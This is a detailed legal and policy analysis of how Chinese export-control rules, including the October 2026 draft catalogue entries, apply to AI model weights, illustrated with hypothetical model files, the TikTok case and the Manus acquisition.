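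A note on technology exports, also on Mondaq, sets out the licensing steps for the catalogue. The exporter of a restricted technology applies before signing a contract. If officials approve, they issue a letter of intent. The exporter then signs the contract and applies for the licence. A company whose technology is on neither list only has to register the contract on the commerce ministry's website after it takes effect.

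### Could "technical data" cover unlisted weights?

Under Article 2 of the Export Control Law, controlled items include technical documents and other data related to the items. Mondaq's guide calls this article crucial to how the law treats weights sent abroad. If the clause alone covered weights, officials would not need to list them.

The clause covers data only if it relates to a controlled item. If a drone maker trained a small vision model to aim one of the listed target-marking lasers, an official could reasonably call the model's weights technical data related to the laser, because a buyer would need them to make the laser work as designed.

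File A has no such link, since the developer did not build it for any listed product. The clause would be too broad if it covered A merely because A can help engineers with many controlled items, as an official might argue. A chemistry textbook would then also be technical data, and exporters could no longer tell from the list what they need a licence for. The developer tuned file C on grid records, so C would come under the clause only if it served listed equipment.

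Article 12 gives officials a more direct way to require a licence. An exporter needs one for an unlisted item if it knows, or should know, that the item may endanger national security or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. If a buyer told the developer that it wanted to use A to design missiles, the developer would have to apply. The rule depends on what an exporter can find out about its customer, so it suits sales better than publication, where the developer doesn't know who will download the weights.

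The commerce ministry has taken steps to enforce Article 12 in other fields. In June 2026 it set up a system for reporting violations involving strategic minerals. Reportable violations include unlicensed exports of unlisted items for forbidden end uses, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. The system does not cover AI models.

The dual-use controls on technology exempt information in the public domain, so they do not cover File B. The catalogue in force has no such express exemption. Mondaq's note concludes that open-source technology could in principle still need a licence, but that officials might be lenient. The October draft would add an exemption to the AI entries.

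### What counts as exporting a model

The State Council's regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Their examples include patent licences, technical services and the transfer of technical secrets. Of these categories, unpublished weights best fit technical secrets.

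Sending file A to a customer in Singapore is an export, whether over a network or on a hard drive. If the developer gives the drive to the customer's engineer in Shanghai, the technology has not yet left China and these regulations do not apply. The Export Control Law is broader. If A were a controlled item under that law, giving it to a foreign company's engineer would be an export even inside China.

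Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the regulations list patent licences as well as assignments, so licensing A to a foreign customer is also an export, even if the developer keeps the intellectual property.

It is harder to say whether a developer exports A by running it on its own servers in Frankfurt, because the developer isn't trading or cooperating with anyone. Mondaq's note, which draws on the lawyers' dealings with officials, suggests that the main question was whether rights to the technology had moved from China to another country. Under that test, a company that kept its rights in China could argue that it had exported nothing. According to Akin, the commerce ministry took a stricter view in October 2026, saying that deploying a restricted model on infrastructure abroad falls within the controls. The ministry was explaining a draft, but the draft leaves the regulations' definition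 of an export unchanged, so a company would be unwise to rely on the older view.

Transfers within a corporate group are not exempt. If the developer gives A to its Singapore subsidiary, that is an export, just as it would be if the recipient were an unrelated company. According to the Mondaq note, a company quite likely also exports technology when staff at a foreign affiliate consult or use it from abroad. Many groups have registered contracts between their own companies for unrestricted technology, which suggests that officials share this reading. The type of access probably matters too. Someone in Singapore who can open the checkpoint directory can copy the whole model, whereas someone who can only send it prompts is much closer to an API customer.

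Officials disagree about whether selling the developer itself to a foreign company counts as exporting technology, since the buyer could acquire every share while A stays on the same cluster in Hangzhou. According to Mondaq's note, some local commerce departments told lawyers that a change of shareholders may transfer technology "through investment". Others said that the phrase refers to a company contributing technology in return for shares, and that there is no export if the technology keeps the same owner.

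The State Council's outbound investment rules, in force since July 2026, are clearer on technology contributed as capital. Zhong Lun reads Article 13 as applying the catalogue to technology that a Chinese investor puts into a foreign company in exchange for equity. On that reading, a developer that set up a company in Singapore and gave it a model as start-up capital would still need a licence if the weights were restricted. For the technologies in the October draft, the temporary registration duty also covers a change to a foreign owner or controller.

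New entries in the catalogue generally do not apply to exports already completed. However, officials told the same lawyers that they may treat continuing work, such as upgrades and maintenance, as a new export. A customer that received a model before it was listed could keep it, but the developer might need a licence to send the next version. The Mondaq guide reports that practitioners disagree about whether each update to a model on a machine abroad is a separate export.

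### The 2020 entries and TikTok

The catalogue has included some AI technology since August 2020, when the ministries added entries on personalised recommendation and AI interaction interfaces. The recommendation entry lists several technologies:

- learning users' preferences through continuous training on large amounts of data
- detecting those preferences in real time
- modelling the features of content
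- matching content to users
- large-scale computing that supports recommendation algorithms

This wording could cover the ranking model of a video app. Such a model consists largely of weights that record which users tend to watch what, so a company that sent the file abroad would be exporting much of what the entry describes. The wording does not fit A, because its developer did not train it to predict what people will watch.

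The interface entry also fits A poorly. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a study of the Manus case, points out that the catalogue controls speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces only if their makers designed them specifically for Chinese or minority languages. A general-purpose model that handles Chinese as one language among dozens would probably fall outside the entry.

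The 2020 revision drew attention because it came just after the American government ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. ByteDance now needed a licence if the sale included its recommendation algorithm, which gave Beijing a veto over the part of the business that buyers most wanted, without any order addressed to ByteDance. The company applied for a licence that September, but the sale did not go ahead.

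Congress passed a new divestiture law in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. In September 2025 a Chinese official said that a settlement could include a licence to use the algorithm, and that Beijing would review the technology export involved. The TikTok joint venture followed in January 2026. American investors held the majority and ByteDance held 19.9 percent. The results of export licence applications are not public, so outsiders do not know what conditions, if any, officials attached to the algorithm.

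TikTok was an unusual case. Mondaq's note, written before the catalogue was revised in July 2025, said that few companies had applied for a licence under the recommendation entry and had their applications formally accepted, even though the entry's wording could cover much of the internet industry. It attributed this to fast-changing technology, vague control parameters, an opaque approval process and companies' poor understanding of the rules. It also said that a company's market share, fame and influence on public opinion might affect whether officials reviewed it. If so, two companies with similar models could be treated differently.

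The law was therefore fairly permissive for a general-purpose model before October 2026. The developer could have sold A's weights to a foreign company in September 2026 and registered the contract afterwards, if the data, secrecy and end-use rules allowed the sale. The commerce ministry could have imposed a temporary restriction, but it would first have had to learn of the sale.

### How Manus was built, sold and taken back

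Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans a task, uses other software to carry it out and delivers the result. Chambers traces its origins to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a Chinese company set up in April 2022, whose engineers reportedly developed the early version. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company with a similar name, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from around 2023 and became the product's public developer.

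The team released Manus in March 2025, raised US$75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. By December it reported annual recurring revenue above US$100 million and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The press reported a price of US$2–2.5 billion, which the parties never confirmed.

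On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would assess Meta's acquisition of Manus under the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. The planning agency and the antitrust regulator also examined the deal. In March the authorities restricted two co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, which cites the Financial Times. Chambers is more cautious about this restriction, because the Wall Street Journal described guidance rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter.

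On 27 April, the planning agency's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The deal had already closed. The agency published one sentence and gave no reasons. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI transaction.

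The parties then had to separate businesses they had begun to combine. By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a plan to buy Manus back for US$2 billion and possibly restructure it as a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Manus told users that it would delete some data from the Meta period, which they could back up and restore. The founders and investors completed the buyback, and in October the parent company announced more than US$500 million in new funding, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

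### The legal basis for the Manus order

It was not obvious why Chinese law applied, since an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The security review covers foreign investment in China, which the Foreign Investment Law defines to include indirect investment. Chambers suggests that officials treated the Singapore company and the research, staff and company in Beijing from which Manus had grown as one continuing project. The order refers to a "project" rather than a company, which supports this explanation. But it is a reconstruction of the officials' reasoning, and a party cannot test it because security review decisions cannot be appealed.

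Lawyers differ on how much export control contributed. Zhou (2026), of the Beijing law firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the deal appeared to raise serious concerns under the technology export rules, because engineers had developed Manus's algorithms and architecture largely in China. Chambers counters that the commerce ministry only listed those rules as something to assess and never announced that they applied. Chambers's narrower account is safer. Technology transfer may well have worried officials, but they acted under their investment review powers, and the AI interface entry would have been a doubtful basis for an order.

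This choice matters for model weights because an export rule applies when technology leaves China, while the security review can apply when a foreign investor gains control of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies, even if no one transfers any files. Control doesn't require a majority stake. Zhou notes that it includes the ability to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

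Before October 2026, Beijing therefore had a firmer legal basis for stopping a foreign company from buying A's developer than from buying a copy of A. A simple licence gives the buyer no control over the developer, so it would not normally lead to an investment review, and A was not in the catalogue. ChinaTalk (2026) argues that the October draft would bring takeovers like that of Manus under export control as well. A company could then no longer escape the rules by moving its registration abroad.

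Manus is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a large weights file. Zhou attributes the company's value to its agent software and its ability to coordinate several models, and much of that depends on people as well as code. The remedy would also work less well for weights. Before the order, Beijing had reportedly demanded that the parties remove any transferred data or technology from Meta, according to The Indian Express' *Why China blocked Meta’s $2-bn deal for Manus AI*. A buyer can return shares and close accounts, but if it had copied a model such as A, Chinese officials would have to take its word that it had deleted every copy.

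### Why export law does not protect weights from theft

Export rules govern people who choose to transfer a technology. If a foreign hacker copies A, the developer has not exported it through trade, investment or cooperation. Even if A were a restricted technology and the developer had left it unencrypted, the theft would not be an unlicensed export by the developer. Officials would have to use the Cybersecurity Law to penalise the developer for poor security.

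An employee who secretly sells A abroad, by contrast, does transfer the file. If A were on either list, the sale could be an export violation as well as a trade secrets crime or espionage. Export law would add another penalty after the loss, but would not have required the developer to limit the employee's access beforehand.

The dual-use rules impose some conditions after a lawful export. The exporter submits documents on the end user and the end use, and the end user promises not to change that use or pass the item on without permission. These promises address resale but do not require encryption, access logs or a limit on copies, so a customer in Singapore could keep controlled weights on a badly protected server without breaking its promises.

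Export controls can still make theft less likely by limiting the number of copies held abroad, on servers that Chinese inspectors cannot readily check. But refusing an export licence does not make the copy on the developer's own cluster in China any harder to steal.

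## The draft export rules of October 2026

Announcement No. 48, issued by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry on 16 October 2026, would add some model weights to the technology export catalogue. It proposes 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The list is still a draft, but a requirement that companies register exports of the same technologies took effect on the day of publication.

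Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries. The firm advises companies not to treat the draft list as law, but to comply with the registration duty even while the list is a draft. The developer of file A therefore has to register before licensing A to a foreign customer, but does not yet need a licence under these entries.

### Where the draft stands

The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November on the range of technologies, the thresholds, the controls and the easier procedures. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. On 1 December, the Korean law firm Yulchon still expected them to settle the final scope after the comment period (*China Moves To Expand Export Controls*, 2026). Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also described the rules as a proposal.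 Neither note is strong evidence that the rules were still a draft on those dates, because law firms often post such notes weeks after writing them.

The July 2025 catalogue, with its two older AI entries on recommendation and interfaces, remains in force until a final version of the revised catalogue takes effect. The registration duty also lasts until then, so it has no fixed end date.

### The registration duty

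An exporter of a listed technology has to register on the commerce ministry's website before the export if:

- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property;
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party;
- the ministry asks for registration in a notice or by other means.

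Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of the second trigger. The duty to register also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. If the developer delivered A to a customer in September and promised a better version for December, it should register before the December delivery.

The form has fields for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. According to ChinaTalk, it also has fields for the technology's code in the draft list and the circumstances of any export without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that the last field may concern open-source releases and code that companies in the same group share with each other.

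Neither case clearly fits the triggers. Publishing A under an open licence permits people abroad to use the model, which sounds like the second trigger, but the developer cannot name the recipients, and the expected value may be zero. Copying A to the developer's own servers in Frankfurt is harder to classify, because the owner stays the same and a company does not need a licence from itself. If a German subsidiary runs the servers under a licence, the second trigger probably applies. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register, so a careful developer would ask the ministry or register anyway.

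Corporate deals raise a similar problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) that the announcement does not define "actual controller", a term that Chinese company law uses for someone able to direct a company in practice. A foreign investor that buys a small stake in A's developer would not normally trigger registration, but might if it also got special voting or veto rights. The announcement also does not address variable interest entities, in which an offshore company controls a Chinese one through contracts instead of shares, so an official would have to decide whether a developer with this structure already had a foreign controller.

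Registration differs from a licence in that the announcement does not require the exporter to wait for approval. It also sets no penalty of its own for failing to register. In answers reprinted by IT之家, the ministry said it aims to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against potential risks. If the developer registers a sale of A, officials could use the information to impose a temporary restriction before the file leaves China.

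### What the large-model entry covers

The most relevant entry restricts exports of the "core technology" of certain large models. This technology includes more than the finished weights, and a developer that publishes the weights may keep the rest private.

| Part of the core technology | What it means for file A | Would publishing the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model's parameters | Yes |
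| Key checkpoints | Important copies that the developer saved during training | No |
| Underlying source code | The developer's own programs for training and running A | No |
| Architecture design | The number, type and arrangement of A's layers | Largely, because users need this information to run the model |
| Training optimisation | Methods for training faster or more reliably across thousands of chips | No |
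| Inference acceleration | Methods for making the finished model answer faster or more cheaply | Usually not |

Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to check whether they are sending any of these parts abroad separately. For example, an engineer in Hangzhou who sent A's training code to a colleague in Singapore could be exporting restricted technology even if the weights never left the cluster.

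The word "key" presumably excludes some checkpoints, because the entry would make little sense if it treated early and late ones alike. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters has all of them from the first hour of training, but its weights are then still close to random and of little use. A checkpoint from the last week is nearly as valuable as the finished model. The developer would have to decide where to draw the line between them.

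### The three tests

A model's core technology needs an export licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

1. Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute test comes out as follows for A, using the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token:

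6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion = 2.28 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is about 23 percent of the limit. The developer could train the same model on about 175 trillion tokens before reaching 10<sup>26</sup>. But A's 2.4 trillion parameters meet the size test, so the developer would need a licence anyway.

A exceeds the size limit but not the compute limit because of its mixture-of-experts design. If every parameter were active for every token, the same training would take about 5.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly six times the compute limit. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers often use this design because they are short of computing power, and that a compute test alone understates how capable their models are. The size test is therefore more important for China.

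The estimate for A leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. Developers also use computing power for experiments and abandoned training runs. The law firms' summaries of the draft do not specify whether any of this computing power counts towards the limit. Counting it would not change the result for A, but could for a smaller model close to the limit.

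ChinaTalk traces the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The figure later appeared in the AI Diffusion rule, an American export control on model weights that the government rescinded in May 2025, and in SB 53, a California law on AI safety.

### Which Chinese models are over the lines

ChinaTalk compared the first two tests with figures from Epoch AI:

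| Test | Chinese models over the line by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None of the released models. The largest training runs took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |

The compute test's threshold is about equal to the compute used in the largest Chinese training runs, so the test would not currently restrict any released Chinese model. It seems intended to cover future models.

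At least two of the four models above the size threshold already have public weights. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in late July, according to Xinhua (2026). It also released a technical report and key training infrastructure. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 13 August. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) describes this as Alibaba's first public release of weights for a model at its top "Max" level.

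The draft would not require a licence for these published weights. It would mainly affect later models and whatever the developers have kept private, such as earlier checkpoints and training code.

Other large models fall below the 2-trillion-parameter line. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, released LongCat-2.0 in July with 1.6 trillion parameters. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that the company trained it on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above the line either. But ChinaTalk expects the next releases from all four companies to cross it, and The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

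### The top-ten test

The third test is meant to identify models of a "global leading level", using public evaluations by well-known testing organisations and large industry platforms in China or abroad. According to ChinaTalk, these evaluations may measure qualities including overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, but the list is open-ended because it finishes with "or others".

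A high place in any one of these rankings might be enough. A translation model with 8 billion parameters could be very cheap to train and rank eighth for training efficiency, even though dozens of models were more capable. Its developer might then need the same licence as the developer of A. ChinaTalk also warns that counting use could bring weaker models under the rules, since a cheap model can attract many users.

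The ranking must hold at the time of export, so a model's status can change even if its weights do not. Suppose a model ranks ninth in March and two American companies each release a better one in April. The model would fall to eleventh, and its developer could export it in May without a licence if it met neither of the other tests and ranked outside every other relevant top ten. A developer planning a sale would have to check the rankings again on the day of delivery.

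Unreleased models raise a different problem, because a model that no outsider has tested cannot appear in a public ranking, however capable it is. A is such a model, but this makes no difference in its case because of its size. However, a developer with an unreleased model of 1.5 trillion parameters could sell the weights privately to a foreign customer before any outsider tested them, and the third test, as worded, would not cover the sale.

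### Five ways to take file A abroad

The ministry's explanation turns on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. For A, the same weights would lead to different results depending on how foreigners used them:

| Route | Who holds a copy of the weights? | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website run from China | The developer, in China | Outside the large-model controls |
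| Installation on a customer's servers abroad | The customer | Export licence |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | The developer, in another country | Export licence, possibly automatic |
| A reduced copy on phones or laptops | Every user, but of a smaller model | Outside the controls if the deployment is "lightweight" |
| Open release | Anyone who wants one | Automatic licence for the first release, no licence once the weights are public |

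API access is the easiest route because A's weights stay in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that this reasoning covers only the service. The developer would have to assess separately any transfer in which its support team sent a foreign customer a checkpoint to help with a technical problem. The ministry's explanation doesn't limit how many answers a customer may collect, so the export rules would do little to stop distillation.

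Installing A at a customer's site in Singapore would require a licence, and the ministry does not include this kind of export in its examples of those that qualify for easier treatment. The customer's country might matter, because the ministry promises more support for technology sharing between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes. The ministry has not explained how this would affect licence applications.

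The developer's own cloud in Frankfurt falls between these two routes. Moving A there would be an export, but an automatic licence might be available where the risks are "relatively controllable". The ministry's example refers to a cloud that the company owns, but many companies rent servers, and Z.ai already offers its models through the American cloud provider Amazon Web Services. If Amazon's staff or systems could open the weight files, an official could reasonably treat the arrangement more like an installation at a customer's site. Putting an API in front of the model would not necessarily solve the problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that moving the weights abroad needs its own analysis even if users only send prompts.

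The route for phones and laptops depends on the word "lightweight", which the ministry has not defined. A version of A for a laptop might have 8 billion parameters, about 0.3 percent of A's total, and would be a different and much weaker model. But a developer can also compress A by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy would take about a quarter of the disk space of the 16-bit original but still have 2.4 trillion parameters. It would need a powerful server, so the developer would struggle to call it a lightweight copy for a device. Jincheng Tongda & Neal likewise advise companies not to rely on a label such as "on-device model".

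The draft rules are surprisingly lenient towards open release by comparison. The developer might wait months for permission to give A to one carefully chosen customer, yet receive an automatic licence to release it to everyone. If officials refused the licence for the customer, the developer could publish the weights and the customer could download them. The developer would then lose exclusive control of A, which is probably the main deterrent to publishing.

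### The puzzle of a first release

The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. This clearly covers File B, because anyone can download its weights. The exclusion would not cover B's unpublished training code, since publishing one part of a model's core technology does not make the other parts public.

The exclusion is harder to apply to A. Its developer could argue that an open release needs no licence, because A becomes public as soon as the upload finishes and the draft does not control public technology. On this argument, exporting A would remove it from the controls.

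The argument probably fails because the exclusion applies to technology that has already become public, and A is still private when the developer starts the upload. The ministry also offers an automatic licence for open-source release, which would have almost no purpose if every release were exempt. Greenberg Traurig agrees and expects a first release to go through the easier licensing procedure.

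For A, the steps would therefore be:

1. The developer checks that A does not also fall under a prohibited entry.
2. It applies for an automatic licence before publishing the weights.
3. It receives the licence and uploads A.
4. A is now public, so later transfers of the same weights need no licence.

The first step matters because the easier procedures apply only to restricted technology. One prohibited entry covers AI that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade defences and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If A met that entry's technical thresholds, the developer could not obtain an automatic licence. Akin also describes a restricted entry for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A model can fall under several entries at once, and passing the easier tests for one would not exempt it from the others.

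The ministry describes the automatic procedure as 即报即出, roughly "file and export". This suggests that officials would not review each model's abilities in depth, but Greenberg Traurig notes that the procedure and the conditions for using it remain undefined. The final rules could require only a simple online form, or they could require test results and give officials time to object, which could delay a release that a developer has already announced.

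A developer might try to avoid the licence by first publishing A on a site in China. Foreigners could then download it, and a later upload to an American site would involve only technology that was already public. The need for a licence would then seem to depend on the order of the uploads, even though foreigners can get A either way. An official could object that posting A on a site open to the world already transfers it abroad. The developer has little reason to try this if an automatic licence is really easy to get.

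It is unclear whether the exclusion would apply if a hacker stole A and posted its weights online. The exclusion gives open-source release and academic papers as examples and adds "other means", which could be read literally to include a leak. The developer could then export, without a licence, a model that it had failed to protect. A ministry official might refuse to count stolen files as public, but a licence requirement would then restrict only the developer's lawful customers, since everyone else could download the leaked copy.

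Modified versions are likely to be a more common problem. Suppose a Chinese software company downloads Alibaba's published 2.4-trillion-parameter model, fine-tunes it on hospital records and wants to install it for a customer in Malaysia. The fine-tuned weights are not public, and the model still meets the size test. On a plain reading, the company would need a licence even if its changes were small.

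The company could perhaps send only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the customer combines with the public model. It would then export far fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but an official could still argue that the adapter is part of a large model's core technology. Akin's and Greenberg Traurig's summaries of the draft do not mention adapters.

### Criticisms and the ministry's replies

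Critics of the draft have concentrated on its thresholds. ChinaTalk objects that the top-ten test does not name a ranking body, even though rankings often differ because they use different tests and scoring methods. The ministry has replied in general terms that the controls are precise and limited, and that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. This fairly describes the compute and size tests, but it does not answer the criticism of the rankings, because a company could apply the top-ten test in good faith and still reach a different result from the official who reads its application.

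The size test, by contrast, is clear, but a developer can avoid it by changing a model's design. If nearly all of A's parameters are in its experts, using about a fifth fewer experts in each layer would reduce A from 2.4 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters. Each token could still pass through the same number of experts, so the active parameters and training compute would stay about the same. The smaller model might lose some knowledge but remain close to A in ability, and it would meet neither numerical test.

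The vague ranking test partly makes up for this. If the smaller model performed well enough to enter a public top ten, its developer would need a licence despite the design change. The ministries could make the test fairer by naming a few rankings and publishing a monthly list of restricted models. But developers would then know exactly which rankings to stay out of, and these steps would not help with models that nobody has tested publicly.

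The ministry regularly revises the catalogue as technology changes. It says that it will remove technologies that are no longer advanced, and it presents the October draft as a routine step in work that began in 2001. Analysts quoted by Global Times agree that the update is routine and add that companies can still export restricted technology if they follow the rules. But Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance", because it covers industries in which China has a growing lead.

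Both descriptions are partly right. The ministries regularly add entries to the catalogue, but ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which they required registration while the new entries were still a draft. Regular revision is also less effective for weights than for factory equipment. If the ministry lowered the size threshold after a developer had exported a model of 1.9 trillion parameters, the foreign recipient would already have everything it needed to run the model.

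The draft's scope may also widen in practice. The ministry says most AI technology could still leave China freely, and only four known models exceeded the size threshold in October. But these were among the country's most important models, and the number will grow if other developers follow Alibaba's plans. The Straits Times warns that restricting very large models could hamper development as companies train ever larger ones. The ministry says it consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the draft, and it asked for comments on the thresholds.

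ChinaTalk is also concerned that companies will rush to release models over the thresholds before the rules become final. A developer that published A now would have to consider the registration duty but would not need a licence under the draft entries. Once A was public, the exclusion would cover its weights under the final catalogue too. A company that rushed might spend less time testing the model for dangerous abilities, and nobody could recall the copies if the company later found a problem.

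If the final procedure for the automatic licence is as quick as the ministry suggests, the developer gains little by publishing A a few months early. It has more reason to hurry with a private sale, which could require a full licence after the catalogue takes effect. The developer could register the sale, deliver the weights and complete the export before then. A contract that promised later versions would be harder to protect, because officials may treat each upgrade as a new export.

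## Whether official texts treat weights as assets or as hazards

The October draft treats publishing file A more leniently than selling a copy to one foreign customer. This is strange if officials think the file is dangerous, and not obviously sensible if they think it is valuable. Officials rarely explain such choices in detail, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from the rules as well as from their public statements.

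### What each rationale would lead a state to write

The asset and hazard rationales differ most on whether the developer's consent matters. Owners may give away their property, so a state that treats weights as assets can mostly let developers decide whether to publish them, and intervene when the country could lose from a transfer. But if the weights are hazardous, the developer's consent to share them doesn't reduce the danger.

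| Question | If weights are assets | If weights are hazards |
|---|---|---|
| May the owner publish them? | Usually, since the owner may value users and reputation more than secrecy | This is the worst case, because nobody can choose the recipients or recall the copies |
| Which models does the rule cover? | Those that are ahead of foreign rivals | Those that could do serious harm, whatever their rank |
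| How do officials judge a transfer? | By who gains from it | By what the recipient, or someone who robs the recipient, could do |
| Must holders resist theft within China? | This matters less to the state, because the file stays in the country | Yes, because a criminal in Chengdu is as dangerous as one abroad |

The most useful of these tests is whether a state allows developers to publish weights. A state worried about danger might still allow publication if officials thought current models were too weak to do serious harm. But danger would then be a poor reason to require a licence for selling the same weights to a single customer.

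Rank is harder to interpret, because a model's danger depends partly on what other people already have. If thousands of groups have a model that finds software flaws as well as A does, defenders have probably used it to fix many of those flaws, and another copy adds little risk. An official who feared misuse could therefore reasonably start with the leading models. A document's failure to mention domestic theft is informative only if the document could have covered it. An export catalogue can't, so the omission is not evidence either way.

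### The commerce ministry's reasons

The ministry's statement of 16 October seems at first to follow the hazard rationale. In Global Times's English version, a spokesperson warned that some of the listed technologies could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired them. The asset rationale does not explain this concern, because terrorists and criminal gangs are not China's commercial rivals.

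The warning is narrower in context. In the Chinese text reprinted by IT之家, the ministry gives the example of AI that writes and modifies malicious code, then defends controlling "this kind of technology" (这类技术). It adds "etc." (等) after the example, so it may have had other entries in mind. But it gives no separate reason for controlling the weights of large models, and it next says that China wants to encourage open-source AI.

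The ministry's reference to "loss of control and improper spread" comes from an earlier answer about AI, biomedicine and solar technology together. Since a solar production line cannot escape human control as people fear an AI system might, the phrase there more likely means that technology reaches people the state did not want to have it. But the ministry later describes the spread and loss of control of AI in particular as a problem that countries should tackle together.

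Officials also use security language about technologies whose value to China seems mainly commercial. The ministry justified the solar entries by pointing to uses in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment. When it restricted a battery technology in July 2025, it cited the technology's growing use in sensitive areas, according to Xinhua. A mention of national security is therefore weak evidence of which rationale officials have in mind.

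A month before the export rules, the standards committee TC260 used almost the same wording about preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The ministry may have coordinated with the committee or just used standard official phrasing. Either way, the wording is weak evidence of why the ministry wanted to list weights.

The treatment of publication points more clearly to the asset rationale. The ministry offers automatic licences to support open-source innovation. Xi Jinping also urged his audience at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, to encourage open source. But he warned in the same speech about how fast AI was advancing, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that limits on openness may now be necessary.

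ChinaTalk argues that releasing weights openly has won Chinese companies trust and worldwide adoption in exchange for some lost revenue. A state can let an owner make this trade if it treats weights as assets, but if it treated them as hazards, it would have to worry about the few downloaders who want to do harm with the model.

The promise of easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization also seems to be about who benefits. The ministry connects it with capacity building, sharing technology and writing common rules, but mentions no duty for members to secure the weights they receive. Without such a duty, the preference looks more like diplomacy than a safety measure. Favouring members can be consistent with a fear of misuse when members take on obligations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and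 gain access to peaceful nuclear technology.

API access is consistent with treating weights as either assets or hazards, because it protects the developer's property and lets the developer stop abuse. But the ministry placed API access outside the large-model controls without mentioning checks on customers. American officials went further in June 2026, when they asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They cited national security and later lifted the restrictions, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

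### Comparing the weights entry with its neighbours

Announcement No. 48 also contains two biomedical controls, one that treats technology almost entirely as a hazard and one that treats it almost entirely as an asset. The first bans exports of certain methods for modifying pathogens, including growing them repeatedly so that they gain new functions. The second covers platforms for developing cell and gene therapies. According to National Law Review, a Chinese company could not sell such a platform abroad but could license it to a foreign company, as long as ownership stayed in China.

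| Entry | What brings a technology under it | What the exporter could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen modification | The method itself | Nothing under the exceptions for platforms and products, which do not apply |
| Gene therapy platforms | Proprietary, reusable technology | License the platform abroad, or use it to serve foreign clients |
| AI-driven malicious code | Technical thresholds, and the ability to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Nothing under the automatic licence, which covers only restricted technology |
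| Large-model weights | Training compute, size, or a place in the global top ten | Publish the weights under an automatic licence, or apply for a full licence to sell a copy |

The malicious-code entry resembles the pathogen ban. Akin's summary defines the entry by what the technology can attack, so a program could qualify however low it placed in public rankings. The hazard rationale clearly explains this entry better than the asset rationale does.

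The weights entry is more like the gene therapy control, though stricter about licensing. A licensee that receives the weights has a complete copy, so keeping ownership in China protects the weights much less than it would protect a platform that the Chinese owner still operates.

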